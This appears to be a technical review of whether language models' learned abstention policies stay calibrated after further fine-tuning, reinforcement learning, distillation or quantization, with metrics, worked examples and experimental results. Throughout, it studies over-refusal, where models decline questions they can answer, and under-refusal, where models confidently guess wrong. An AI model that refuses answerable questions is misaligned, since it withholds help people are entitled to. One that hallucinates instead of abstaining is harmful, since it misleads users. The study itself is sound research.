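# Do learned abstention policies stay calibrated after further training, distillation or quantization?

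## What an abstention policy is and what it means for it to be calibrated

An abstention policy is a rule that determines which questions a language model answers and which it declines because its answer would probably be wrong. The rule can be applied outside the model, by withholding any answer whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. Developers can also train the model to abstain, by continuing its training on examples where the reply is "I don't know". Either kind of policy is calibrated if it matches the model's capability boundary, which separates the questions the model answers correctly often enough to be worth answering from those it doesn't.

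That boundary can move. Suppose a firm tests a model on maritime insurance law, finds nine answers in ten wrong, and trains the model to decline such questions, which is a good policy at that point. A year later, the firm trains the same model on textbooks and case reports until it could get eight in ten right. If the model still declines these questions, users get "I don't know" from a model that could have helped them (over-refusal). But because the new training consisted entirely of questions with answers, it may instead have made the model stop abstaining on every subject, including patent law, where it is no more accurate than before and should still abstain (under-refusal). Calibration drift is any such change in how abstention, or confidence, relates to correctness after someone alters the model.

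### Three reasons to decline

Much of the literature uses "abstention" more broadly. In their 2025 survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues define it as any refusal to answer a query. They group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. In their framework, a system scores how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its draft answer, and how acceptable the question and answer are. If any of these scores is zero, the system abstains outright.

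*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each ground for abstaining. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is harmful. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" represents questions beyond the model's knowledge.

The last example is slightly unfortunate because the novel does not exist, so the question has no answer for a model to learn. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives a better example of missing ability, a question about where Blaine Willenborg was born. The model fine-tuned in the ordinary way answered New York, and the one trained to abstain declined. The correct answer is Miami, which a better-informed model could have given.

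The grounds for abstaining need separating because changes to the model affect them differently. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that people commonly decide what counts as harmful, while the boundary between known and unknown depends on the model. A lock-picking tutorial does not become acceptable because a model gets better at writing it, and a question about who wrote a nonexistent novel remains unanswerable. (Some unanswerable questions are exceptions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) counts six kinds, including questions whose answer has changed since training and questions that nobody can answer yet. Newer training data could make some questions of either kind answerable.) Drift here therefore concerns abstaining for lack of ability.

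Much of the evidence still comes from questions without answers, because researchers can use them without finding out what the model knows. *Abstain-R1* (2026) presents the SelfAware benchmark as a test of self-knowledge, yet reports only how often a model declines the benchmark's 1,032 unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers a range of situations in which a model should not answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses false premises and invented concepts, alongside an equal number of answerable questions.

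After R-Tuning, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters declined 99% of a set of questions about made-up things, such as the typical lifespan of a Leogoteo, while the original model declined 2%. This shows that the model has learned to decline, but not that it declines only when it should. If the figure falls after further training, that is decent evidence of under-refusal. Questions of this kind cannot reveal over-refusal, because a model that declined everything would score 100%.

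Safety refusal, declining because a request is harmful, is a different decision from abstaining for lack of knowledge, but the two seem related. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts and compared the internal activations of six models on them. The shift from an answerable prompt to a refused one pointed in similar directions for both kinds of refusal, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 (1 would mean identical). But a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, transferred better in one direction than the other. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while those trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only about 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The "knowledge" prompts also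 rely on fictional or unsupported referents.

So a finding that fine-tuning erodes safety refusals is only a hint about abstention, and such findings are labeled wherever they appear below. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) makes a similar separation for benchmarks, because safety refusals would confound a score meant to measure capability.

### How a model learns to abstain

Researchers usually train an abstention policy by first sampling the model's answers to a set of questions whose right answers are available. They label a question "known" if the model succeeds and "unknown" if it fails. They then fine-tune the model to give the right answer to the known questions and to say "I don't know" to the unknown ones.

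R-Tuning is the historical example, although its main version differs from the recipe people now cite it for. Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answer in every target and appended "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. A variant called R-Tuning-R replaced the answers to unknown questions with one of sixteen expressions of ignorance, but they preferred the main version, partly because replacement discards correct answers. They also ran the model over the training questions only once. Another variant, R-Tuning-U, sampled ten answers per question, used entropy to measure how much the answers varied, and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain, so it didn't need to check any answer against the truth.

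Yang and colleagues combine sampling and replacement. In their simplest method, the model answers each question ten times, and the question counts as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.1, so one correct answer was enough. With the same data, a stricter threshold would have produced a model that abstained more often. Such labels are also noisy. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, attribute much of the noise near the boundary between known and unknown questions to lucky guesses and formatting failures.

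The noise in the labels matters less here than when they were made. The labels describe one model at one moment, and training then turns that description into behaviour. *KARL* (2026) criticises the amount of work this creates, since knowledge boundaries vary across models and developers have to probe each one extensively to make new labels.

The boundary may shift even during a single round of training. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the untuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 37.8% of the test questions correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning on questions from the same domains raised this to 63.7%. Some of that gain presumably came from learning what form of answer the test expects. But labels made before training would have marked as unknown many questions of a kind that the model could soon have answered. R-Tuning-R, which used such labels, produced a model that answered 44.1%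 of the questions with 86% accuracy, or about 38 correct answers per hundred questions, roughly the same as the untuned model. Whether it could have answered more if pressed is a separate question, which belongs with the experiments on fine-tuning.

### Measuring the fit

A made-up case with 100 questions is enough to define the usual measures. The model learned to abstain when it could answer 40 of them correctly. Further training then raised the number to 60, and the model now behaves like this:

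| Questions | Model answers | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before, correct now | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong before, correct now | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Wrong before, wrong now | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

For the 45 abstentions, "now" refers to the answer the model gives when it must answer. To get these answers, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first lets the model answer or refuse, then asks the refused questions again with a prompt that does not allow refusal.

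Judged by what the current model can answer, it should answer 60 of the questions and abstain on the other 40. This treats one correct answer as proof that the model can answer a question. How sure a model should be before answering depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were warranted, here 30 of 45, or 67%. Abstention recall is the share of warranted abstentions that the model made, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The over-refusal rate is the share of questions the model should have answered but didn't, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The under-refusal rate is the share it should have abstained on but answered, here 10 of 40, or 25%, and always equals one minus recall. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.71 here.

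We learn very little from the refusal rate alone, which is 45% here. Pan and colleagues note that a prompt to be cautious will raise it without making the model any better at choosing what to refuse.

Two further measures apply to confidence scores, meaning any number that estimates the chance of being right. Suppose the model attaches 90% to each of the 55 questions it answers and 30% to each of the 45 it declines. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups questions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

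ECE = Σ (group size ÷ all questions) × |accuracy − confidence|

Accuracy is 45/55 in the confident group and 15/45 in the other, so ECE is 0.045 + 0.015 = 0.06, which is fairly small.

AUROC measures discrimination instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example gives 0.75.

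Calibration can worsen while the ranking of questions by confidence stays the same. Suppose a later change to the model halves every score, to 45% and 15%, but leaves the answers unchanged. ECE rises to 0.285, while AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the questions has not changed. A policy that abstains below 50% confidence would now decline all 100 questions, but lowering the cut-off to 30% would restore the old behaviour exactly. If the ranking itself had worsened, no cut-off would have helped. Recalibration, which means refitting the scale or the threshold on new data, can therefore correct the scale of the scores but not their ranking.

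Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to refusals directly. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A single reply reveals neither probability, so they estimate the correlation from the counts of the two passes, assuming that a Gaussian copula (a pair of correlated bell curves with a cut-off on each) links the two probabilities. The counts in the table give an index of about 0.69. In a comparison of five models, they used system prompts to raise and lower refusal rates. Between the most and least cautious runs, a popular F-score for factual accuracy shifted by 0.54 on average, relative to its size, and the index shifted by 0.07. The index moved more for single models, by 0.42 in one case, so it is less stable than the average suggests.

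### Which model is the yardstick?

All the figures above take the current model as the reference, but many papers instead use the initial model, before abstention training. An and Xu (2025) give a clear example in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. They call a question known if the initial model answered it correctly and unknown if it did not. They then score the tuned model on whether it still answers the known questions and abstains on the unknown ones. In their grid of outcomes, they put a dash in the cell for unknown questions that the tuned model answers correctly, and they leave that cell out of all their formulas.

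If we apply this to the 100 questions, using the model from before the further training as the initial one, only 40 now count as known. The model declines 2 of them, so over-refusal drops from 25% to 5%, and abstention precision rises from 67% to 96%. The 13 questions that the model has become able to answer but still declines are the drift, yet they now count as successes. The 7 that it learned to answer and does answer no longer count in either measure.

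The blank cell is not necessarily small in practice. In An and Xu's experiment, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4% during abstention training, so at least 10.6% of the questions went from wrong to correct. The published scores do not show how many more the tuned model could have answered but declined.

This scoring is common. An, Lou and colleagues reuse the grid and call it "widely used". Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score also counts refusals of questions that the earlier model answered correctly, and they explicitly exclude questions that only become answerable later.

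Using the initial model's knowledge to judge abstentions gives researchers a fixed reference for comparing ways of teaching abstention to the same starting model. If each tuned model were its own reference, a method that destroyed knowledge could score well because the model declined questions it had lost the ability to answer. But the fixed reference also penalizes a model for declining questions it can no longer answer, even though declining them would be correct after a lossy compression. The initial model is therefore a misleading reference for studying drift, whether the later model has lost knowledge or gained it.

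*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a later version of the model as its reference. It adds abstention to a model that handles images and text after the model has adapted to its task, and measures how many of the adapted model's correct answers are lost, so newly acquired answers are protected. But this reference will also become outdated if training continues. Only a new measurement of the current model, such as the second pass, can distinguish a policy that still fits the model from one that only matches its old labels.

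### Four ways of changing a model

Most of the evidence on drift concerns four operations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example answers. It can add knowledge, but it can also teach the model to answer every question rather than abstaining when it should.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model's attempts at problems when an automatic check finds them correct, for example when the final number matches the solution. The common form gives no reward for abstaining, which Ravikumar interprets as selection against abstention.

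Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. The student may learn to answer and abstain where the teacher does without gaining the knowledge that made those choices sensible.

Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, to save memory and time. Basic versions involve no further training, so any shift in abstention is a side effect of rounding.

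## What theory predicts when the model changes and the policy does not

Whether a model should answer a question depends on its chance of being right and on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t lies between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

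p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the penalty determines the threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for pattern recognition systems. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarizes the cost-based version as abstaining when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should predict only when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds 1 − c, which is the same threshold written in terms of c.

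Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed writing the rule into the question itself. Under their "explicit confidence targets", the question states both the threshold t and the penalty, so that the model can adjust to the stakes. (They mistakenly give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their own formula gives 3.) An updated version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, mostly gives t points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which leaves the best decisions unchanged.

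The right choice between answering and abstaining depends only on which side of the threshold p falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A model can therefore improve a great deal without its abstention policy becoming outdated, because the policy goes wrong only on questions where p crosses the threshold.

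### Scoring by accuracy alone

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors, which puts the threshold for answering at zero. Answering then scores p on average and abstaining scores nothing, so answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, which a random guess has a 1-in-365 chance of getting right.

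Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between datasets, training methods and models, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmark. The common form of RLVR uses the same scoring directly as the reward.

Theory predicts under-refusal even if the model isn't overconfident. A model with perfect estimates of its chances would still guess, because always guessing maximizes the score. But a real training run may stop well short of that policy. The expected gain from guessing is p, the probability of a correct answer, so a question with a 1% chance of success offers only a hundredth of a point. The incentive to stop abstaining is therefore weakest on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly, where abstaining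 matters most.

Adding a penalty to the reward fixes the incentive for one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered. TruthRL, an earlier method, uses a penalty of 1 and so aims at a threshold of 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation, another earlier method, trains a separate model for each penalty. A developer who later wants a stricter policy can't get it just by adjusting a setting on such a model.

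### When ability moves and the policy stays

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Answering then scores 2p − 1 on average, where p is the chance of being right, so the threshold is 0.5. The model has a 0.8 chance of being right on 500 of the questions, 0.4 on another 300, and 0.1 on the last 200. Its policy is to answer the first 500 and decline the rest, which is optimal and has an expected score of 500 × 0.6 = 300.

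| Model | Chance of being right (500 / 300 / 200 questions) | Score with old policy | Score with refitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 300 | 300 |
| After further training | 0.9 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 400 | 520 |
| Weakened copy | 0.4 / below 0.5 / below 0.5 | −100 | 0 |

Further training makes the middle group worth answering, but the old policy still declines it. This is over-refusal, and it forgoes 120 points. It would be easy to miss in practice because the score rises from 300 to 400, so the policy seems to still work well.

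In the weakened copy, which might come from heavy compression, the old policy still answers 500 questions but now loses 0.2 points on each. It would score higher by answering nothing. This is under-refusal, even though the policy hasn't changed and nobody has rewarded guessing.

Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of the further-trained model. The model would get 680 questions right on average if it answered all 1,000, compared with 660 under the refitted policy and 450 under the old one. With the penalty, however, answering everything would score 360, which is lower than the old policy's score.

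Declining a question that the model could answer loses at most 1 point, but answering one it should have declined loses up to t/(1 − t), or 9 points when the threshold t is 0.9. So when the threshold is strict, keeping an old policy can lose many more points if the model has become weaker than if it has become stronger.

### Would a policy based on confidence adjust by itself?

The old policy in the example decides by question type. It answers the first group because the original model was good at that group. A policy that instead answers whenever a confidence score exceeds 0.5 could have made both adjustments without retraining. It would start answering the middle group when that group's score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, and stop answering the first group when that group's score fell to 0.4.

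For a fixed abstention policy to stay calibrated when the model changes, the confidence score has to come from the current model and stay on the right side of the threshold as ability changes. The decision to answer also has to depend on that score. An external cut-off guarantees this, but training a model to say "I don't know" may not. The training labels record which questions the model got wrong, and the model could fit them by learning that the right response to questions about minor officials or obscure films is usually "I don't know", without using its own confidence.

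In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer trivia questions only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. The tuned model was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a control trained on labels from a different model. Moon calls what it had learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge. A sense of which questions are generally hard would not change when this particular model learned the answers, so the policy's calibration should drift much like that of a policy based on question types. The result may not hold for other models, since in a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own labels gave slightly better selection than training on another model's.

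Models without this special training also made little use of a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, the models had little room to abstain more, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Raising the threshold also lowered abstention without the line. Telling the models the probability that their answer was right barely helped. They then averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

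*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a larger model, Gemma 27B. The model's confidence, measured beforehand, predicted whether it would abstain. When given no threshold, it tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%. In a statistical model fitted to its decisions under stated thresholds, a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Under a policy like this, abstention should change in the right direction when confidence changes, though perhaps not by enough.

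### Why confidence can be calibrated, and what should disturb it

Even a policy that follows confidence closely will fail if further training makes the confidence wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of when this should happen. They measure confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same thing (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and taking the share of answers in the largest group.

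Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct text. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, lowering the most common answer's probability to 60% would reduce this loss from 0.696 to 0.673. A model that could easily learn this correction should already have done so during training.

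Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no correction of this kind can reduce its loss. The rest of the argument is less secure. They assume that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn, and they give a partial proof that these corrections are easy when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. (Kalai and colleagues have a simpler version of the argument, which covers calibration at a single threshold.)

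The theory's prediction depends on the kind of further training. SFT also minimizes cross-entropy, so it should leave this kind of confidence calibrated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLVR and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, don't minimize cross-entropy. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out. Chain-of-thought reasoning should also make calibration worse, because a model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the start.

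Suppose a question has two candidate answers, with chances of 0.6 and 0.4 of being right, and the model gives the first with probability q. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6, but expected accuracy, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, is highest at q = 1. A reward for accuracy therefore favours giving the best guess every time, however doubtful it is. In the limit, all 50 samples would agree on every question, so agreement could not be used to tell which answers were right.

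Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This comparison fits the theory well but covers only one model family.

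The errors also differed in direction. Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up a fairly small share of the samples.

The prediction about SFT applies only to questions like those in the training data, and it assumes that training stops before the loss on unseen examples starts to rise. Long fine-tuning on a small dataset could violate both conditions.

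SFT could preserve this kind of confidence and still ruin the abstention policy. Cross-entropy loss trains a model to match the frequencies in its training data. If the new data contain an answer to every question, the loss is lowest when the model never abstains on questions of that kind. If they contain "I don't know" labels made for an earlier model, the loss is lowest when the current model reproduces those labels, regardless of which questions it can now answer.

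The theory doesn't cover basic quantization, because rounding the weights doesn't minimize a loss over answers. A proof about on-policy distillation is covered with the distillation experiments.

### Distorted scale and lost discrimination

Now suppose that training leaves the model's abilities unchanged but doubles the log-odds of its confidence. The odds of p are p/(1 − p), and doubling the log-odds squares the odds. A question with a true chance of 0.75 has odds of 3 to 1, which become 9 to 1, so the model's confidence becomes 0.9. For a true chance of 0.25 it becomes 0.1, and for 0.5 it is unchanged.

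With a threshold of 0.5, no score has crossed the threshold, so the policy makes the same decisions as before even though calibration error has gone up. With a threshold of 0.9, the policy now answers questions whose true chance is only 0.75. (At exactly the threshold, answering and abstaining are worth the same, so we assume the policy answers.) Each of these questions earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5 points on average. If training had halved the log-odds instead, the same policy would have declined every question with a true chance between 0.9 and about 0.988.

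Recalibration can undo this damage, either by halving the doubled log-odds or by raising the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.988.

Some real post-training looks roughly like this example. Moon compared SFT checkpoints with the preference-trained checkpoints that followed them in four open training recipes. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Adjusting a single temperature, a number that divides the log-odds, removed nearly all of the difference in calibration. AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in every recipe, so the models still ranked their answers about as well as before. Scores on Moon's test of whether to answer or abstain improved over the same stage in all four recipes, which makes sense if those decisions depended little on confidence. This is a reason not to infer a worse abstention policy from worse-calibrated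 confidence alone.

Results from larger models are consistent with distortion that matters mainly at strict thresholds. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. All four scored above zero when the penalty was 1 but below zero when it was 3 or 9, so at the higher penalties they would have scored better by always abstaining. Either overstated confidence or too little attention to the stated threshold would produce this pattern.

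*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) proves that for some models with realistic properties, even the best single temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, leaves the model miscalibrated. A more flexible rescaling can correct more irregular distortions, as long as higher scores still mean higher chances of being right.

That condition can fail when training affects subjects differently. Suppose training on legal texts doubles the log-odds for legal questions only. A legal question with a true chance of 0.75 now gets a score of 0.9 and ranks above a geography question correctly scored at 0.85. No single cut-off can accept the geography question and reject the legal one, but separate cut-offs for each subject can. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes something similar for image classification, after showing that Chow's rule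 is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors.

Moon's results suggest this is a practical concern. At a threshold of 0.75, a rescaling fitted on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied to another, PopQA, did worse than always abstaining. A rescaling fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious.

A model can lose discrimination and still have an expected calibration error of zero. Suppose the further-trained model in the first example, with chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, now reports 0.68 for every question. This matches its average accuracy, so its expected calibration error is zero, but a cut-off can only accept all the questions or none of them. With a penalty of 1, the best choice is to answer everything, which earns 360, while a confidence score that separated the groups would allow 520. If the penalty is 3, the model does best by answering nothing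 and scoring 0, although answering only the first group would have earned 300.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, treat this loss as a separate term called ranking error. It is the gap in accuracy between the best possible selection of a given size and the selection that the score makes. If the model in the example answers 800 questions, the best selection is 82.5% accurate and a blind one averages 68%, so the blind selection's ranking error is 14.5 percentage points. Their analysis and experiments confirm that order-preserving recalibration, such as temperature scaling, does little to reduce this error.

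To recover the missing points, a developer needs a score that contains different information. Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that draw on richer features of the input or combine several models. For a language model, a probe might provide such a score if the model's activations still distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Otherwise, the model needs more training.

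## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning

In theory, fine-tuning can make a model abstain more or less often, depending on the new data. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, produced both outcomes from the same model. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and, separately, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They trained one version only on ordinary answers and another with the usual abstention training, in which "I don't know" was the target reply in four-fifths of the examples. They then tested every version with a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know".

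| Version (% correct / wrong / declined) | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50.0 / 17.0 / 33.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 / 25.3 |
| Tuned on answers only | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 38.1 / 6.9 |
| Tuned with "I don't know" labels | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 |
| Tuned with CRaFT (described below) | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |

After training on answers only, the model almost stopped abstaining. This was clearly harmful on TriviaQA, where wrong answers rose by 17 percentage points and correct ones by 1. On MMLU, the effect depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a 1-point penalty, the score per hundred questions rose from 33 to 39, so the untuned model had been too cautious. With a 3-point penalty, the score fell from −1 to −22.

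After training with the "I don't know" labels, the model declined far more TriviaQA questions than before and answered fewer correctly. On MMLU it declined less often than the untuned model, even though most of its training examples were refusals.

### Labels that go out of date during training

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know why abstention training makes models decline questions they could have answered. With no option to decline, the untuned model got 66.8% of the TriviaQA questions right, compared with 45.4% after abstention training. (Tuning on answers only also cut the figure, to 55.0%, so the refusal labels probably aren't to blame for the whole loss.)

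They propose two causes. In a "static conflict", two questions have nearly identical activations but opposite labels, because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. In a "dynamic conflict", a question becomes answerable during training but keeps the "I don't know" label it got beforehand, so calibration drifts within a single training run.

To look for dynamic conflict, they ran a "rehearsal" in which they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly with near certainty, which should add little new knowledge, and then retested it on the full set. For multiple-choice questions, they defined correctness as the probability the model gives to the right option. Correctness rose for 3,571 (69%) of the 5,175 MMLU questions where it was initially below 0.5.

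That figure probably overstates the problem because it counts any rise, even from 0.20 to 0.21. The published counts don't show how many questions crossed 0.5. Only about 13% of the questions that began at 0.5 or above rose, so part of the change may be a general flattening of the probabilities. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, only about 12% of the low-scoring questions improved after most rehearsals, and 22% after the longest one.

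CRaFT, the proposed remedy, has two stages. The first (steps 1 and 2) measures what the model knows and how training changes that knowledge, and the second (steps 3 to 5) builds the training set.

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question. Certainty is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option or, for open questions, when its ten sampled answers resemble each other.
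2. Run the rehearsal and measure correctness again.
3. Keep the questions above a correctness threshold as candidates for normal answers. Below the threshold, keep only the questions whose correctness fell during the rehearsal, as candidates for "I don't know", and discard the others.
4. Select the normal-answer candidates about which the model is most certain and the "I don't know" candidates about which it is least certain.
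5. Fine-tune the original model on this selection.

CRaFT never updates a label. It predicts which labels will go out of date and leaves those questions out.

Zhu and colleagues score the results with a formula that simplifies to

score = % correct − % wrong × (initial % correct ÷ initial % wrong)

For this model the ratio is about 2, so each wrong answer loses 2 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of two-thirds. Compared with ordinary abstention training, CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 to 34.0 on MMLU and from 18.8 to 21.5 on TriviaQA.

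CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but its gain came from declining more often. On MMLU, correct answers fell by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12 points. This raises the score under the paper's penalty for wrong answers, but would lower it if the penalty were less than about 0.9 times the credit for a correct answer.

They also tested the rehearsal filter without selecting by certainty. Compared with ordinary abstention training, the filter alone lowered the share of correct answers in all eight comparisons (two models on four test sets). If outdated labels were the main cause of over-refusal, removing them should have raised that share. The filter may also have made the remaining refusal labels more consistent, and so taught the model to refuse more firmly. The evidence that knowledge shifts during training is stronger than the evidence that these shifts cause much over-refusal.

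Zhu and colleagues didn't ask the tuned models the declined questions again, so we can't tell how many the models could have answered. But Zhu and colleagues do object to judging a tuned model's refusals by what the initial model knew, which is what An and Xu do.

### Abstention inflation

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as a third option to logic questions whose conclusion is either true or false given the premises. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation".

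When the models had to answer the questions they had declined, without the option to decline again, they got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Assuming a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, they knew about 32% of the answers, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Whether this is over-refusal depends on the threshold. A user who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right would be happy for the model to decline a group of questions it gets 66% right. But the models don't appear to use confidence carefully when they choose "Unknown". When Ling and colleagues replaced it with a random word, such as "Cerulean", the models picked that word almost as often. Adding the extra option to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

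One study compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes to find out where needless abstention, meaning abstention on answerable questions, comes from. At the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and needless abstention. On one of the two logic datasets, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of needless abstention. At the two largest sizes, 26 and 31 billion parameters, tuning still improved accuracy, but the gap in abstention between base and tuned models had largely closed, partly because the larger tuned models abstained less and partly because the larger base models abstained more.

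Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning doesn't distinguish between declining a question because it has no answer and declining one because it is hard. Both kinds of example end in the same reply and receive the same training signal. Ling and colleagues didn't test this directly.

The released Gemma models may also have had training other than SFT. Olmo 3 7B allows a cleaner comparison because it has separate checkpoints for different kinds of training. Adding the option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" in the last eight layers by an average of 13.9 in the SFT checkpoint, 4.7 in the base model, and 0.6 in a checkpoint trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. SFT therefore looks like the main source of the effect, at least in this model.

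### New facts and lost abstention

The opposite problem appears when a model learns new facts from examples that all contain answers. In *SEAT* (2025, later revised), Shen, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each of three datasets. One describes contracts between fictitious companies, another fictitious authors, and the third covers news from the first half of 2025, which neither model had seen.

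They then asked 187 questions about other invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". They had checked that the original models decline such questions. Human judges counted a reply as abstention only if it both clearly admitted not knowing and referred to the content of the question.

| Share of invented questions declined after training on contracts / authors / news | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
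|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| LoRA | 0% / 13% / 0% | 5% / 15% / 6% |
| Experience replay | 81% / 49% / 65% | 64% / 73% / 78% |
| SEAT | 95% / 98% / 98% | 100% / 99% / 100% |

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, eliminated abstention. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, gave very little protection. All the methods in the table reproduced the new facts almost perfectly, so SEAT's advantage doesn't come from learning less.

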